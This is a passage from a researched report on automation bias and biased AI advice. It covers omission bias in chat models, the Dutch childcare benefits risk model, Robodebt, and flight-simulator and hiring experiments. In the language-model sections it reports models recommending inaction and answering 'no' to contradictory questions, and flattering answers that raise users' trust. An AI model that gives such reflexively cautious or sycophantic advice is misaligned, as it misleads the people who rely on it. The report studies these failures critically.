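People had probably learned a slightly different rule, rather than just needing time to start paying attention again. They carried the error over to images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer and on which the aid had never advised. In the third experiment, people who had already used the aid classified 3.7 of five such images in the direction of its error, compared with 2.7 for those who had not yet used it. Inattention would not obviously push people in one direction.

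Two common safeguards worked poorly. One group practised without the aid first and made few errors, but its error rate on the difficult images rose from 7% to 37% as soon as the aid was switched on. In that experiment, 81% of participants noticed that the aid made mistakes, but noticing was not enough to prevent errors.

Warnings helped somewhat more. In Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people told that an aid was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its errors than people told that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But people who read the warning and used the aid still made more mistakes than people who worked alone.

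### Omission bias in language models

Many people now ask language models for advice on personal and moral questions. Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, and so to favour doing nothing. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. But when weighing harms and benefits conflicted with following a moral rule, the models recommended inaction more often than people did.

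Most of the models also tended to answer "no", however the researchers worded the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias answers "no" both when asked whether the person should leave the call to help and when asked whether they should stay on it. These answers contradict each other, so at least one must be bad advice, whatever one's moral views. Cheung and colleagues found the same biases in everyday dilemmas from the online forum Reddit.

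Some of the moral preferences that models appear to show in such tests may be reactions to the format of the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that changing the labels of two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral choices. This makes it harder to tell what a model favours, but it is still a problem for users, whose advice can depend on how they phrase the question.

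### How preference ratings can add bias

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. Developers then tune it to be a useful chatbot, partly on people's ratings of its answers. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model to find out which stage produced the biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version tuned for chat had strong omission and yes–no biases. The version with only pretraining did not, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments.

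Ratings could produce such a bias in much the same way as the face classifier did. In the standard method, raters choose between pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give higher scores, r, to the kind of answer they prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Further training makes high-scoring answers more common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the result is

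tuned probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(r/β)

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose the original model is equally likely to recommend acting or waiting, the two answers are equally sound, and raters prefer the cautious one 55% of the time. The difference in score is then only 0.2. But if β is 0.1, the tuned model recommends waiting 88% of the time.

One rater may find a "no" sensible, and another may find "no" to the reversed question equally sensible, so the contradiction appears only when someone compares the two answers. Maier told Dolan that ratings alone were not enough to detect such biases, and recommended the consistency tests that cognitive psychologists use. Ratings may also reward flattery. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study in *Science* in which flattering answers increased users' trust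 in a model and their preference for it, but made them less willing to repair conflicts with other people.

However, the Llama comparison does not show that the ratings are the cause, because it covers one family of models and tuning for chat involves more than ratings. Pretraining can also be a source of bias. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (2025) examines a different error, in which a model favours an option that beat its alternatives in the past over one with a higher absolute reward. It presents preliminary evidence that this occurs even without tuning or human feedback. Different biases may well have different origins, and changing the ratings will not remove a bias that came from the pretraining text.

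### Do newer models have the same biases?

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 cognitive biases. Later research suggests that whether more advanced models are less biased depends on the kind of task. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gave several families of models experiments originally designed for people. Large advanced models often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as how likely something is. On questions about preferences, however, more advanced models responded more like people, including showing human biases.

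Medical tests also give mixed results on whether larger or more capable models are less prone to bias. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026) simulated patients who arrived with a wrong diagnosis in mind. Their mistaken belief reduced the accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5 by 39 percentage points, but that of the more capable GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro by only 7 to 9. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) found no steady improvement with size in the Qwen3 family. On its measure of stereotyped associations, the smallest model scored 0.22, mid-sized models 0.37 to 0.38 and the largest 0.34. The smallest model's low score probably reflects a weak grasp of stereotypes more than fairness.

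Several of these models were already old when the results came out, so the omission bias that Cheung and colleagues found may or may not persist in the latest ones. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that greater capability reduces some biases and leaves others in place. Less bias is also not always an improvement. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (2026) argues, much as Gigerenzer does about people, that some mental shortcuts work well, so developers have to decide which ones to keep.

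A biased model does harm only if someone acts on its advice, and Cheung and colleagues did not test whether people do. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that people facing everyday moral dilemmas trusted human advisers more than language models but were equally persuaded by both. Omission bias could therefore plausibly pass from a model to its users, though none of these studies measured this.

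### Hiring with a biased recommendation

A University of Washington experiment measured how far people follow a biased recommendation. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 online participants four minutes to choose three of five job candidates for interview. Two were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, which hid the study's purpose and identified inattentive participants.

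Each participant made one choice without recommendations and three with them. The researchers simulated these recommendations to control the bias. In the "moderate" condition, the recommendations matched or reversed the racial preferences of three real language models. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs such as nurse practitioner and construction manager.

| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Participants choosing mostly white candidates |
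|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People reproduced moderately biased recommendations almost exactly and resisted severely biased ones only slightly. They followed the bias equally in both directions, so the participants' own prejudice is not a good explanation for this.

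The four qualified candidates were equally good, so following the recommendation never meant choosing a worse one. Using it as a tie-breaker was reasonable, and the experiment cannot show whether people would have passed over a stronger candidate to follow it. Each participant also saw only one example of each level of bias, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. Real recruiters often choose among many similar applicants without seeing the totals, so human review could fail to correct a biased tool even if each choice looked defensible.

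The most promising remedy was an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link groups with ideas, in this case race with social status. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13% among people who took the test before choosing. The evidence in the paper is weaker. Taking the test first changed how participants treated high- and low-status jobs overall, but none of the follow-up comparisons between specific groups was statistically significant, and the analysis did not show that people followed biased recommendations less.

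Neither participants' scores on the test nor their hiring experience predicted their choices. People who called the recommendations unimportant barely changed their choices when a severe bias matched familiar stereotypes, but changed them by 49% on average when it contradicted those stereotypes. They seem to have been on guard only against the kind of bias they expected.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

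An employer could fairly object that these experiments don't resemble a job. The participants were mostly new to the task, worked for a single session and had little to lose by being wrong. The disease was invented, so no one's health depended on their answers. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the learned bias lasts, and in their face task, people working alone lost most of their initial bias after the first block. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, errors on the difficult images also fell by about half after the aid was removed.

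But short experiments can also understate the problem. The bias in the face task was still growing over 300 trials, and a recruiter or radiologist may see that many cases in a few weeks. Experience might protect professionals, but studies of doctors given wrong AI advice provide little reason to expect this.

There is little field evidence. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. The clinicians seem to have worked out the model's criteria and adopted them. This supports the idea that people learn from models in the workplace, but a case study of one group cannot rule out other causes, and learning from a good model would be welcome.

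In hiring, recommendations are easier to study than the recruiters who receive them. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* reports that real recommendations from one vendor had a significant adverse impact on Black and Asian applicants. Curry (2026), in *Stanford Study*, identifies the tool as Pymetrics, which assesses applicants through online games. These records show that biased recommendations reach employers on a large scale, but not that they change recruiters' judgement.

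The objection is strongest where people soon find out whether they were right. A radiologist who orders a biopsy gets a result, which can correct a bad habit and provide a sound label for the next model. Recruiters, like the selectors at St George's, get no such result for the applicants they reject. An employer could test for the effect by occasionally giving staff cases without a recommendation, both before introducing the tool and for months afterwards. It could then check whether their unaided decisions move towards the tool's errors.

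## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from its officials' past checks and chose which applications they would check next. During the childcare benefits scandal of those years, the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Many had made only a small mistake on a form. The authority demanded repayments that easily reached tens of thousands of euros, and some families lost their homes.

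The benefit's design made large repayments likely. The state reimburses a third of childcare costs for high earners and up to 96% for low-income families. It pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement afterwards. Poorer families therefore receive the most and have the most to repay if an official later decides they were not entitled to the money.

### How the model scored an application

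Staff at Toeslagen, the authority's benefits office, built the "risk classification model" in 2013 for childcare and rent benefits. State secretary Alexandra van Huffelen explained it to parliament in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). The model learned from thousands of examples of correct and incorrect applications, at first mostly ones that officials had checked by hand. It used several dozen indicators, such as income, number of children and the distance between home and daycare. A feature that was common among the incorrect examples and rare among the correct ones raised the risk score.

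Each month the model gave every pending application a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated the model in its report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Toeslagen told the authority that staff in principle checked every application above 0.8, and then the next highest. One employee put the number checked at 100 a month. That cannot have been true throughout, because the model selected about 26,000 childcare applications over 80 months, an average of more than 300 a month. According to Van Huffelen's letter, the number depended on how many staff were available.

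One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Van Huffelen gave two reasons for including it. The first was the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The second was that, in the staff's experience, applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes had trouble applying and made more mistakes. The second reason would have justified offering these applicants help, but the model gave them a higher risk score.

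Dutch citizens with a second nationality scored the same on the indicator as those with only Dutch nationality, so it did not directly affect the many Dutch citizens from immigrant families. The government argued to Amnesty that asking only whether someone was a Dutch citizen did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this, and the regulator had already found the indicator unlawful and discriminatory. A foreigner's entitlement depends on lawful residence, for which the model had no indicator.

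The model held back the draft decision on a high-scoring application until a caseworker had reviewed it, but did not itself decide who received the benefit. New applicants sometimes waited several months for their first payment. Existing recipients kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase. Caseworkers who suspected a mistake asked for documents and could reduce or stop the benefit if the documents did not arrive. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits office, reports that staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of the selected cases.

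### What the caseworkers knew

The tax authority told the regulator that caseworkers did not know why the system had selected a file. Van Huffelen's letter adds that they did not know the score either. Amnesty gives the same account but relies on the regulator's report, so its account is not independent confirmation.

Hiding the score did not rule out anchoring, because a file's arrival on the desk was itself a sign that something might be wrong. The caseworker had no specific concern to confirm or dismiss, and could not tell parents why their file had been selected. Amnesty reports that parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer. In 2021 the office tried out a different selection tool on 500 rent benefit applications, and caseworkers knew the reason for each selection and told the applicant.

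There is only weak evidence that automation bias caused the caseworkers' harshness. The benefits office's study compared 1,200 files selected by the model with 1,200 selected for review in other ways. The useful comparison is for childcare, where the other files came from a simple rule that treated large benefits as risky. Staff handled the two groups much alike. The law required them to send a reminder before stopping a benefit, but of the parents who had not fully answered a first letter, only 71 of 221 in the model's group and 14 of 197 in the other group got one.

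Two outside professors validated the study, but the office's own staff reviewed the files and did not judge whether the original decisions were right. The study also included no comparison with unflagged applications, so it cannot show whether a flag of any kind made caseworkers more suspicious. It does suggest that a flag from the model had much the same effect as one from a crude rule.

### How suspicion can confirm itself

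Because fraud records cover only the people whom officials chose to check, the officials' suspicions can pass into a model trained on those records.

Suppose two large groups of families, A and B, each make mistakes in 10% of their applications. After a fraud alert about group A, officials check the 100 most suspicious files from that group and find mistakes in 40. They also check 100 randomly chosen files from group B and find mistakes in 10. A model trained on these files will estimate the risk at 40% for group A and 10% for group B.

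The office can check 100 files a year, and it sends them all to the group with the higher estimated risk. From now on these are ordinary files from group A, so officials find 10 mistakes a year. After five years the records show:

| | Files checked | Mistakes found | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 | 90 | 15% |
| Group B | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The estimate for group A has fallen, but it will never fall below 10%, so nobody checks group B again. Group A accounts for 90% of all recorded mistakes.

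The loop gets worse if the checks are unreliable. Suppose that, once the model is running, lost papers and unanswered letters lead officials to record another 30 correct files in every 100 as mistaken. They then "find" 40 mistakes a year in group A. The estimate stays at 40%, and the model appears to have been right from the start. The same careless checks would have produced 40 recorded mistakes in group B too.

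The Dutch system had all the parts of this loop. The office used the results of model-selected checks as new training examples. Van Huffelen acknowledged in her letter that staff wrongly corrected benefits when parents did not send documents or when the office failed to record them properly. Some of these errors probably went back into the model as examples of incorrect applications, though nobody has established how many. Parents rarely got such errors corrected, as the nearly 93,000 selected applications led to only 3,700 formal objections. Yet in the childcare sample, 46 of the 67 people who objected or asked for a revision succeeded.

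Caseworkers could also flag a person for "deviant handling", which sent every later application or change straight to a manual check. They used this flag in 39% of the childcare files selected by the model and 31% of the comparison files. The instructions were unclear about when to use it. The flag seldom led to a new request for documents, but it kept the same people under review.

However, the office also checked some randomly chosen applications, which is the standard way to break such a loop. As the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, it gave the indicator less weight. The office removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. The new examples partly corrected the assumption that the designers had built into the model, but this took more than five years.

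The inequality persisted after the indicator was removed. Van Huffelen's letter reports that people without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000 were over-represented among the 1,000 highest childcare scores. This is partly because poorer families receive larger benefits. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights studied all childcare benefit applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to face a check, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). That figure covers all checks, including those that did not involve the model.

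### How a small mistake became a large debt

The authority could reclaim the whole benefit over a missing signature or because a parent had not paid their full share of the costs. Suppose a mother has childcare costs of €10,000 and receives €9,600 in benefits, but pays only €300 of the €400 she must cover herself. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she owes the full €9,600. A proportionate rule would reimburse 96% of the €9,900 actually paid, so she would owe €96.

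According to Amnesty, parents whom officials had labelled as fraudsters and who owed more than €3,000 automatically received a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which barred them from repaying in instalments. Officials gave this label in 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare cases that the model selected, but in only 612 of 66,828 rent cases. The benefits office's study suggests that the automatic threshold may explain the difference, since childcare debts were larger. The authority also had a financial motive to be severe, because its fraud detection was supposed to recover enough money to pay for itself.

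Parents could go to court, but the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, until October 2019.

The model and these rules caused different harms. If officials had used the model with a proportionate rule, the mother would have owed €96, though she might still have faced a discriminatory check and months of delay. If they had applied the all-or-nothing rule without the model, they would have opened some other family's file and ruined that family instead.

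Officials ruined many families whom the model had not selected. The model selected more than 80,000 people across both benefits, and the government's compensation agency later recognised about 5,500 of them as victims. By June 2021, 19,000 parents had already received compensation. In the childcare sample, the agency recognised as victims 146 of 500 applicants selected by the model and 145 of 500 in the comparison group. The sample was not representative of all applicants, but such similar results are hard to reconcile with the popular account that an algorithm falsely accused thousands of parents.

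Much of the worst treatment came from investigations that people had started. A special team looked for organised fraud, often by targeting a childcare provider and then the parents who used it. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. In another case, an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Amnesty calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal. That description is fair, because the model affected who came under suspicion but the rules and the courts largely determined the consequences.

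### Who answered in the Netherlands

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the whole cabinet resigned the following month. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed on as caretaker, won the election in March and led the next cabinet.

In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority that nationality was not a criterion for selecting people for checks. The head of Toeslagen admitted only in April 2019 that the tax authority's statements had been wrong or incomplete. Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* reports that the regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax authority had misled investigators several times. The regulator imposed two fines, both paid by one part of the state to another, of €2.75 million in 2021 and €3.7 million in 2022. The second was for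 a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

Public prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. Dutch case law also protects the central state from prosecution, so a criminal case would have needed individual suspects.

A second, broader parliamentary inquiry examined why the scandal had happened. The Tweede Kamer published the inquiry's report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), in February 2024. The inquiry found that the risk model had no statistical correction for bias and had led to unequal treatment and stigma. Its chair, Van Nispen (2024), said that all three branches of the state had been blind. That seems right, given what parliament, the tax authority and the courts each did, but a finding against all three is hard to turn into consequences for anyone in particular.

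Compensation starts at €30,000 per parent, and parents with greater losses can claim more. The government had finished nearly all the full assessments by 2026, according to its progress report, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). The additional claims are taking much longer. Four in five parents choose to make them through a foundation called SGH, which completes about 300 cases a month, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). SGH would need to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027.

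The compensation scheme has also made mistakes in the opposite direction. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that sources close to the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 or more each, that comes to at least €600 million, which the ministry will not reclaim. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and people with genuine claims waited longer as a result. If the figure is right, counts of recognised victims, including those used above to judge the model's part, are only a rough measure of who was harmed.

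In November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the state had acted unlawfully towards the children of one affected mother and could have foreseen the harm to them, according to *Rechter oordeelt* (Van Arendonk, 2026). Members of parliament have since questioned the government about the ruling.

### Robodebt, where nobody had to check

Dutch caseworkers had the power to clear a file, even though they knew little about why they had it. Australia's Robodebt scheme removed the human check at the step that mattered most, the calculation of the debt. Before the scheme, staff who saw a mismatch with tax records would normally look for evidence of what a welfare recipient had earned and when. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to provide that evidence, sometimes for work done years earlier. If they did not, the system estimated their income from the annual tax figure:

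assumed fortnightly income = annual income ÷ 26

Welfare entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, so averaging annual income across fortnights worked only for people with steady earnings. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. He then loses his job, correctly reports no income and receives A$550 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. His earnings for the year are A$26,000, so the formula assigns him A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when he had no work.

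Say that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, a simplified version of the real rule. The system then concludes that he should have received A$450 less each fortnight:

13 × A$450 = A$5,850

He owes nothing but gets a demand for A$5,850. An office free of prejudice would have sent the same demand, but a caseworker with his payslips would have seen the mistake in minutes.

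In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. In July 2023 a Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income this way would be unlawful without new legislation, but that the cabinet approved the scheme without knowing this. Holmes concluded that Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding.

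The commission did much more than the Dutch inquiries to trace the decision to named people. Consequences followed slowly. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. They included two former department heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, whom it could no longer discipline because they had left the service. A further class action settlement in 2025 promised victims A$475 million from the government, not from the officials.

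The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in June 2024 not to investigate them. The agency's inspector criticised its commissioner for not fully withdrawing from that decision despite a prior connection with one of the six. The agency opened an investigation in February 2025.

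## The flight simulator experiments that defined automation bias

Dutch caseworkers did not know why the model had picked a file, so they had little to check its choice against. In the late 1990s, psychologists working with NASA tested people who had the correct information on the same screen as the machine's advice. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the method and results in detail.

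Eighty students each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button when any of four gauges entered its red zone, and another when their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had only the gauges and the map. The other half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always accurate.

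The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events. It gave no prompt on six, which allowed omission errors, and a wrong instruction on the other six, which allowed commission errors. The table shows the average number of correct responses.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no prompt (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction (6) | 2.1 | about 6 |
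| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the aided students followed 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none. These commission errors have no comparison rate because the other group received no wrong instructions.

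Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it. Skitka and colleagues reported in their abstract that people without the aid did better, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

### When reliance becomes a bias

With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about 6 fewer where it was wrong. That is a net gain if every mistake matters equally. But if a mistake on the 12 failures matters twice as much as any other, the loss grows to the equivalent of more than 12 correct responses, and the students would have been better off without the aid.

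Relying on the aid without checking can also be rational. It gave 94 instructions, of which six were wrong, so a student who checked them all would have caught one error in about every 16 checks. Checking is worthwhile if

cost of one check < (6 ÷ 94) × cost of following a wrong instruction

Reliance becomes a bias when people keep skipping checks that would be worth making, given the stakes and what they know about the machine. A glance at a gauge is clearly worth the effort for a pilot about to shut down a healthy engine. A student taking part in an experiment for course credit had much less to lose by skipping it.

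Some evidence suggests that the students had crossed that line. On average, they estimated that 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was about 94%, so they believed that almost one in five was wrong. They gave this estimate after the flights, so some may have learned to distrust the aid too late. But they also gained little by skipping checks, since they followed the moving target no better than the other group and found the task just as hard.

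### False alarms in the cockpit

Professional pilots have more training than students and more reason to take engine problems seriously. In their 1998 paper *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who were used to computerised cockpits in simulated flights where they could make both types of error.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

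The pilots broke a rule they knew, so ignorance cannot explain the error. Unquestioning trust in the computer may not explain it either. Aviation Today suggests that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt himself before he doubts the equipment.

### Why people stop checking

Skitka and colleagues thought automation bias arose mainly because people save effort where they can. They also suggested that people treat the computer as an authority and feel less responsible for a task they share with it, as they do when they share a task with other people. In earlier research, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

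Skitka tested whether people notice contrary evidence and dismiss it, or never look at it. In the study, 200 students read scenarios about an aeroplane, a car or a nuclear power plant in which a computer and the gauges disagreed, along with how reliable each source was. With both sources in plain view, the students showed no overall preference for the computer, and in the aeroplane scenario they mostly chose the more reliable source. This is evidence against the authority explanation and suggests that the students in the simulator followed wrong instructions because they had not looked at the gauges.

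In the scenarios, students also tended to favour whichever source recommended action, such as stopping the car or shutting down the reactor, over one that recommended carrying on. In the simulator, the aid typically recommended action when the gauges indicated that none was needed. Some of the commission errors may therefore have had little to do with automation.

Later simulator research found that some people do look at the contradictory reading, but then either discount it or fail to take it in. Glickman and Sharot's face experiment gives some support to the authority explanation, because people deferred more to answers they believed came from a machine. But a face task, unlike a written scenario, doesn't tell people exactly how reliable the machine is, so they may use the fact that an answer came from a computer mainly as a substitute for that information.

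Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both types. This is weak evidence for diffusion of responsibility, since anyone who had left the checking to the aid might well say so afterwards. Another experiment tested the idea by comparing 48 pairs with 48 people working alone. Having a second crew member made no difference to either type of error, but the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, which may have kept them busy.

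The same experiment tested several ways of getting people to check. Telling them that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the on-screen instructions. Teaching them about omission and commission errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six. It had no effect on omission errors, probably because people have no instruction to check when one is missing and must notice the problem themselves.

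Limited attention best explains this difference. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that automation bias overlaps with complacency, which is poor monitoring of a machine that seems to be working, and that both arise from the same processes of attention and decision-making. When people have other work to do, they stop watching whatever the machine appears to be handling.

This fits Bainbridge's point that it is ironic to ask people to check a machine that outperforms them, since watching for rare failures is exhausting and people do it badly. Bainbridge also warned that operators lose the practice they would need to take over, so they need more training than before. A more accurate machine can make reviewers less vigilant, because someone who sees one error in 1,000 cases has less reason to expect the next one than someone who sees one in ten.

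### Answering for accuracy

People may check automation less because they feel less responsible for the result, so Mosier and colleagues tested whether making pilots accountable would help. Imposing accountability had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable for their performance, and for how they used the automation, checked it more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern in parallel studies of students and commercial pilots. The link between feeling accountable and checking may mean only that careful people do both.

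Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 2000 follow-up gives better evidence that accountability itself can reduce errors. Students whom they held accountable for their overall performance on the flight task, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors, while accountability for other aspects of the task did not help. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more mistakes, but not among students whom the researchers held accountable.

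Professional pilots are already accountable for what happens on board, which could explain why making them accountable to an experimenter as well changed little. The students had no such accountability until the researchers imposed it.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, overstate the evidence when they conclude that accountability "lacks empirical support" as a remedy. Their review covers research published since 2015, so it leaves out the experiment from 2000. They base the conclusion on an earlier review and on one experiment in which 93 people selected job candidates, where stressing their responsibility for the decision did not make them check more. But telling people that they are responsible does not make them accountable in Bovens's sense, which requires a forum that can question them.

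Whether people check a machine's output also depends on what they have to answer for. Robodebt's targets for debt notices and the Polish managers' fear of scrutiny both gave staff a reason not to check.

### Newer experiments

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, nearly half of whom took part in a single study about identifying aircraft. In that study, people who knew little about AI tended to distrust it, people who knew a moderate amount relied on it too much, and those who knew the most struck the best balance. Across the review, professional experience and subject knowledge protected people best, but not completely. Explanations of the machine's reasoning often made people trust it more without helping them spot its errors.

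The review may overstate how common automation bias is because Romeo and Conti searched for papers that used terms such as "automation bias" and "over-reliance". Researchers who studied machine advice and found no such bias would have had less reason to use those terms.

Even so, three of the studies found no general tendency to follow the machine. One found selective adherence, with participants more willing to end a teacher's contract after a low score if the teacher's name sounded Moroccan rather than Dutch. In the other two, police officers and mental health practitioners favoured recommendations that matched their own judgement. Romeo and Conti object that this cannot explain why some people express doubts about a machine's advice and follow it anyway. Both tendencies probably exist. Automation bias lets through the machine's errors about anyone, while selective adherence lets through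 more of its errors about people the reviewer already distrusts.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found that people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, in an experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report*. The 2,784 participants reviewed ten suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI from tables in company reports. The researchers controlled the suggestions and randomly required some participants to correct any errors they flagged. The two groups differed only in how much work it took to disagree, so the result is unusually direct evidence that the extra effort discouraged corrections.

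Scepticism about AI was the best predictor of good performance. The researchers had measured it a week earlier in a survey that seemed unrelated. Because attitudes can't be assigned at random, this does not show that making staff more sceptical would make them more accurate. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect, so paying for accuracy may not substitute for making people explain their decisions to someone.

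### Experts doing familiar work

Most of this evidence comes from people doing unfamiliar tasks with little at stake. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that this could explain much of the automation bias researchers have found. Of the studies they collected, nine found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine tested online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others tested people with relevant training on work they would not normally do, such as medical students labelling articles by topic. Three studies of experts doing familiar tasks found much weaker evidence of the bias, and the four studies that found none also tested experts on familiar tasks.

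This is a serious objection, although it rests on few studies and the count is inexact, since five, two and three make ten rather than nine. The online workers also more often had to predict the future, which is harder and may itself increase reliance on a machine. And the pilots who shut down a healthy engine were experts doing familiar work, though in a simulator where nobody could die.

The objection means that the students' 65% cannot be applied to a hospital or a benefits office, but it weakens the comparisons within each experiment much less. Judging by their own reports of effort, the students with the aid were no less motivated than those without it, yet they missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for those without it. Beck and colleagues' participants were all online workers, so a lack of motivation cannot explain why those with more work to do corrected fewer errors.

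Online workers differ from professionals in more than expertise. They are paid to finish quickly, so they have little in common with a specialist who has time to examine a case and a stake in getting it right. They are much more like a caseworker who has a daily quota and an unfamiliar file, and who never learns what happens to the claimant.

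## Doctors given wrong AI advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Each radiologist graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

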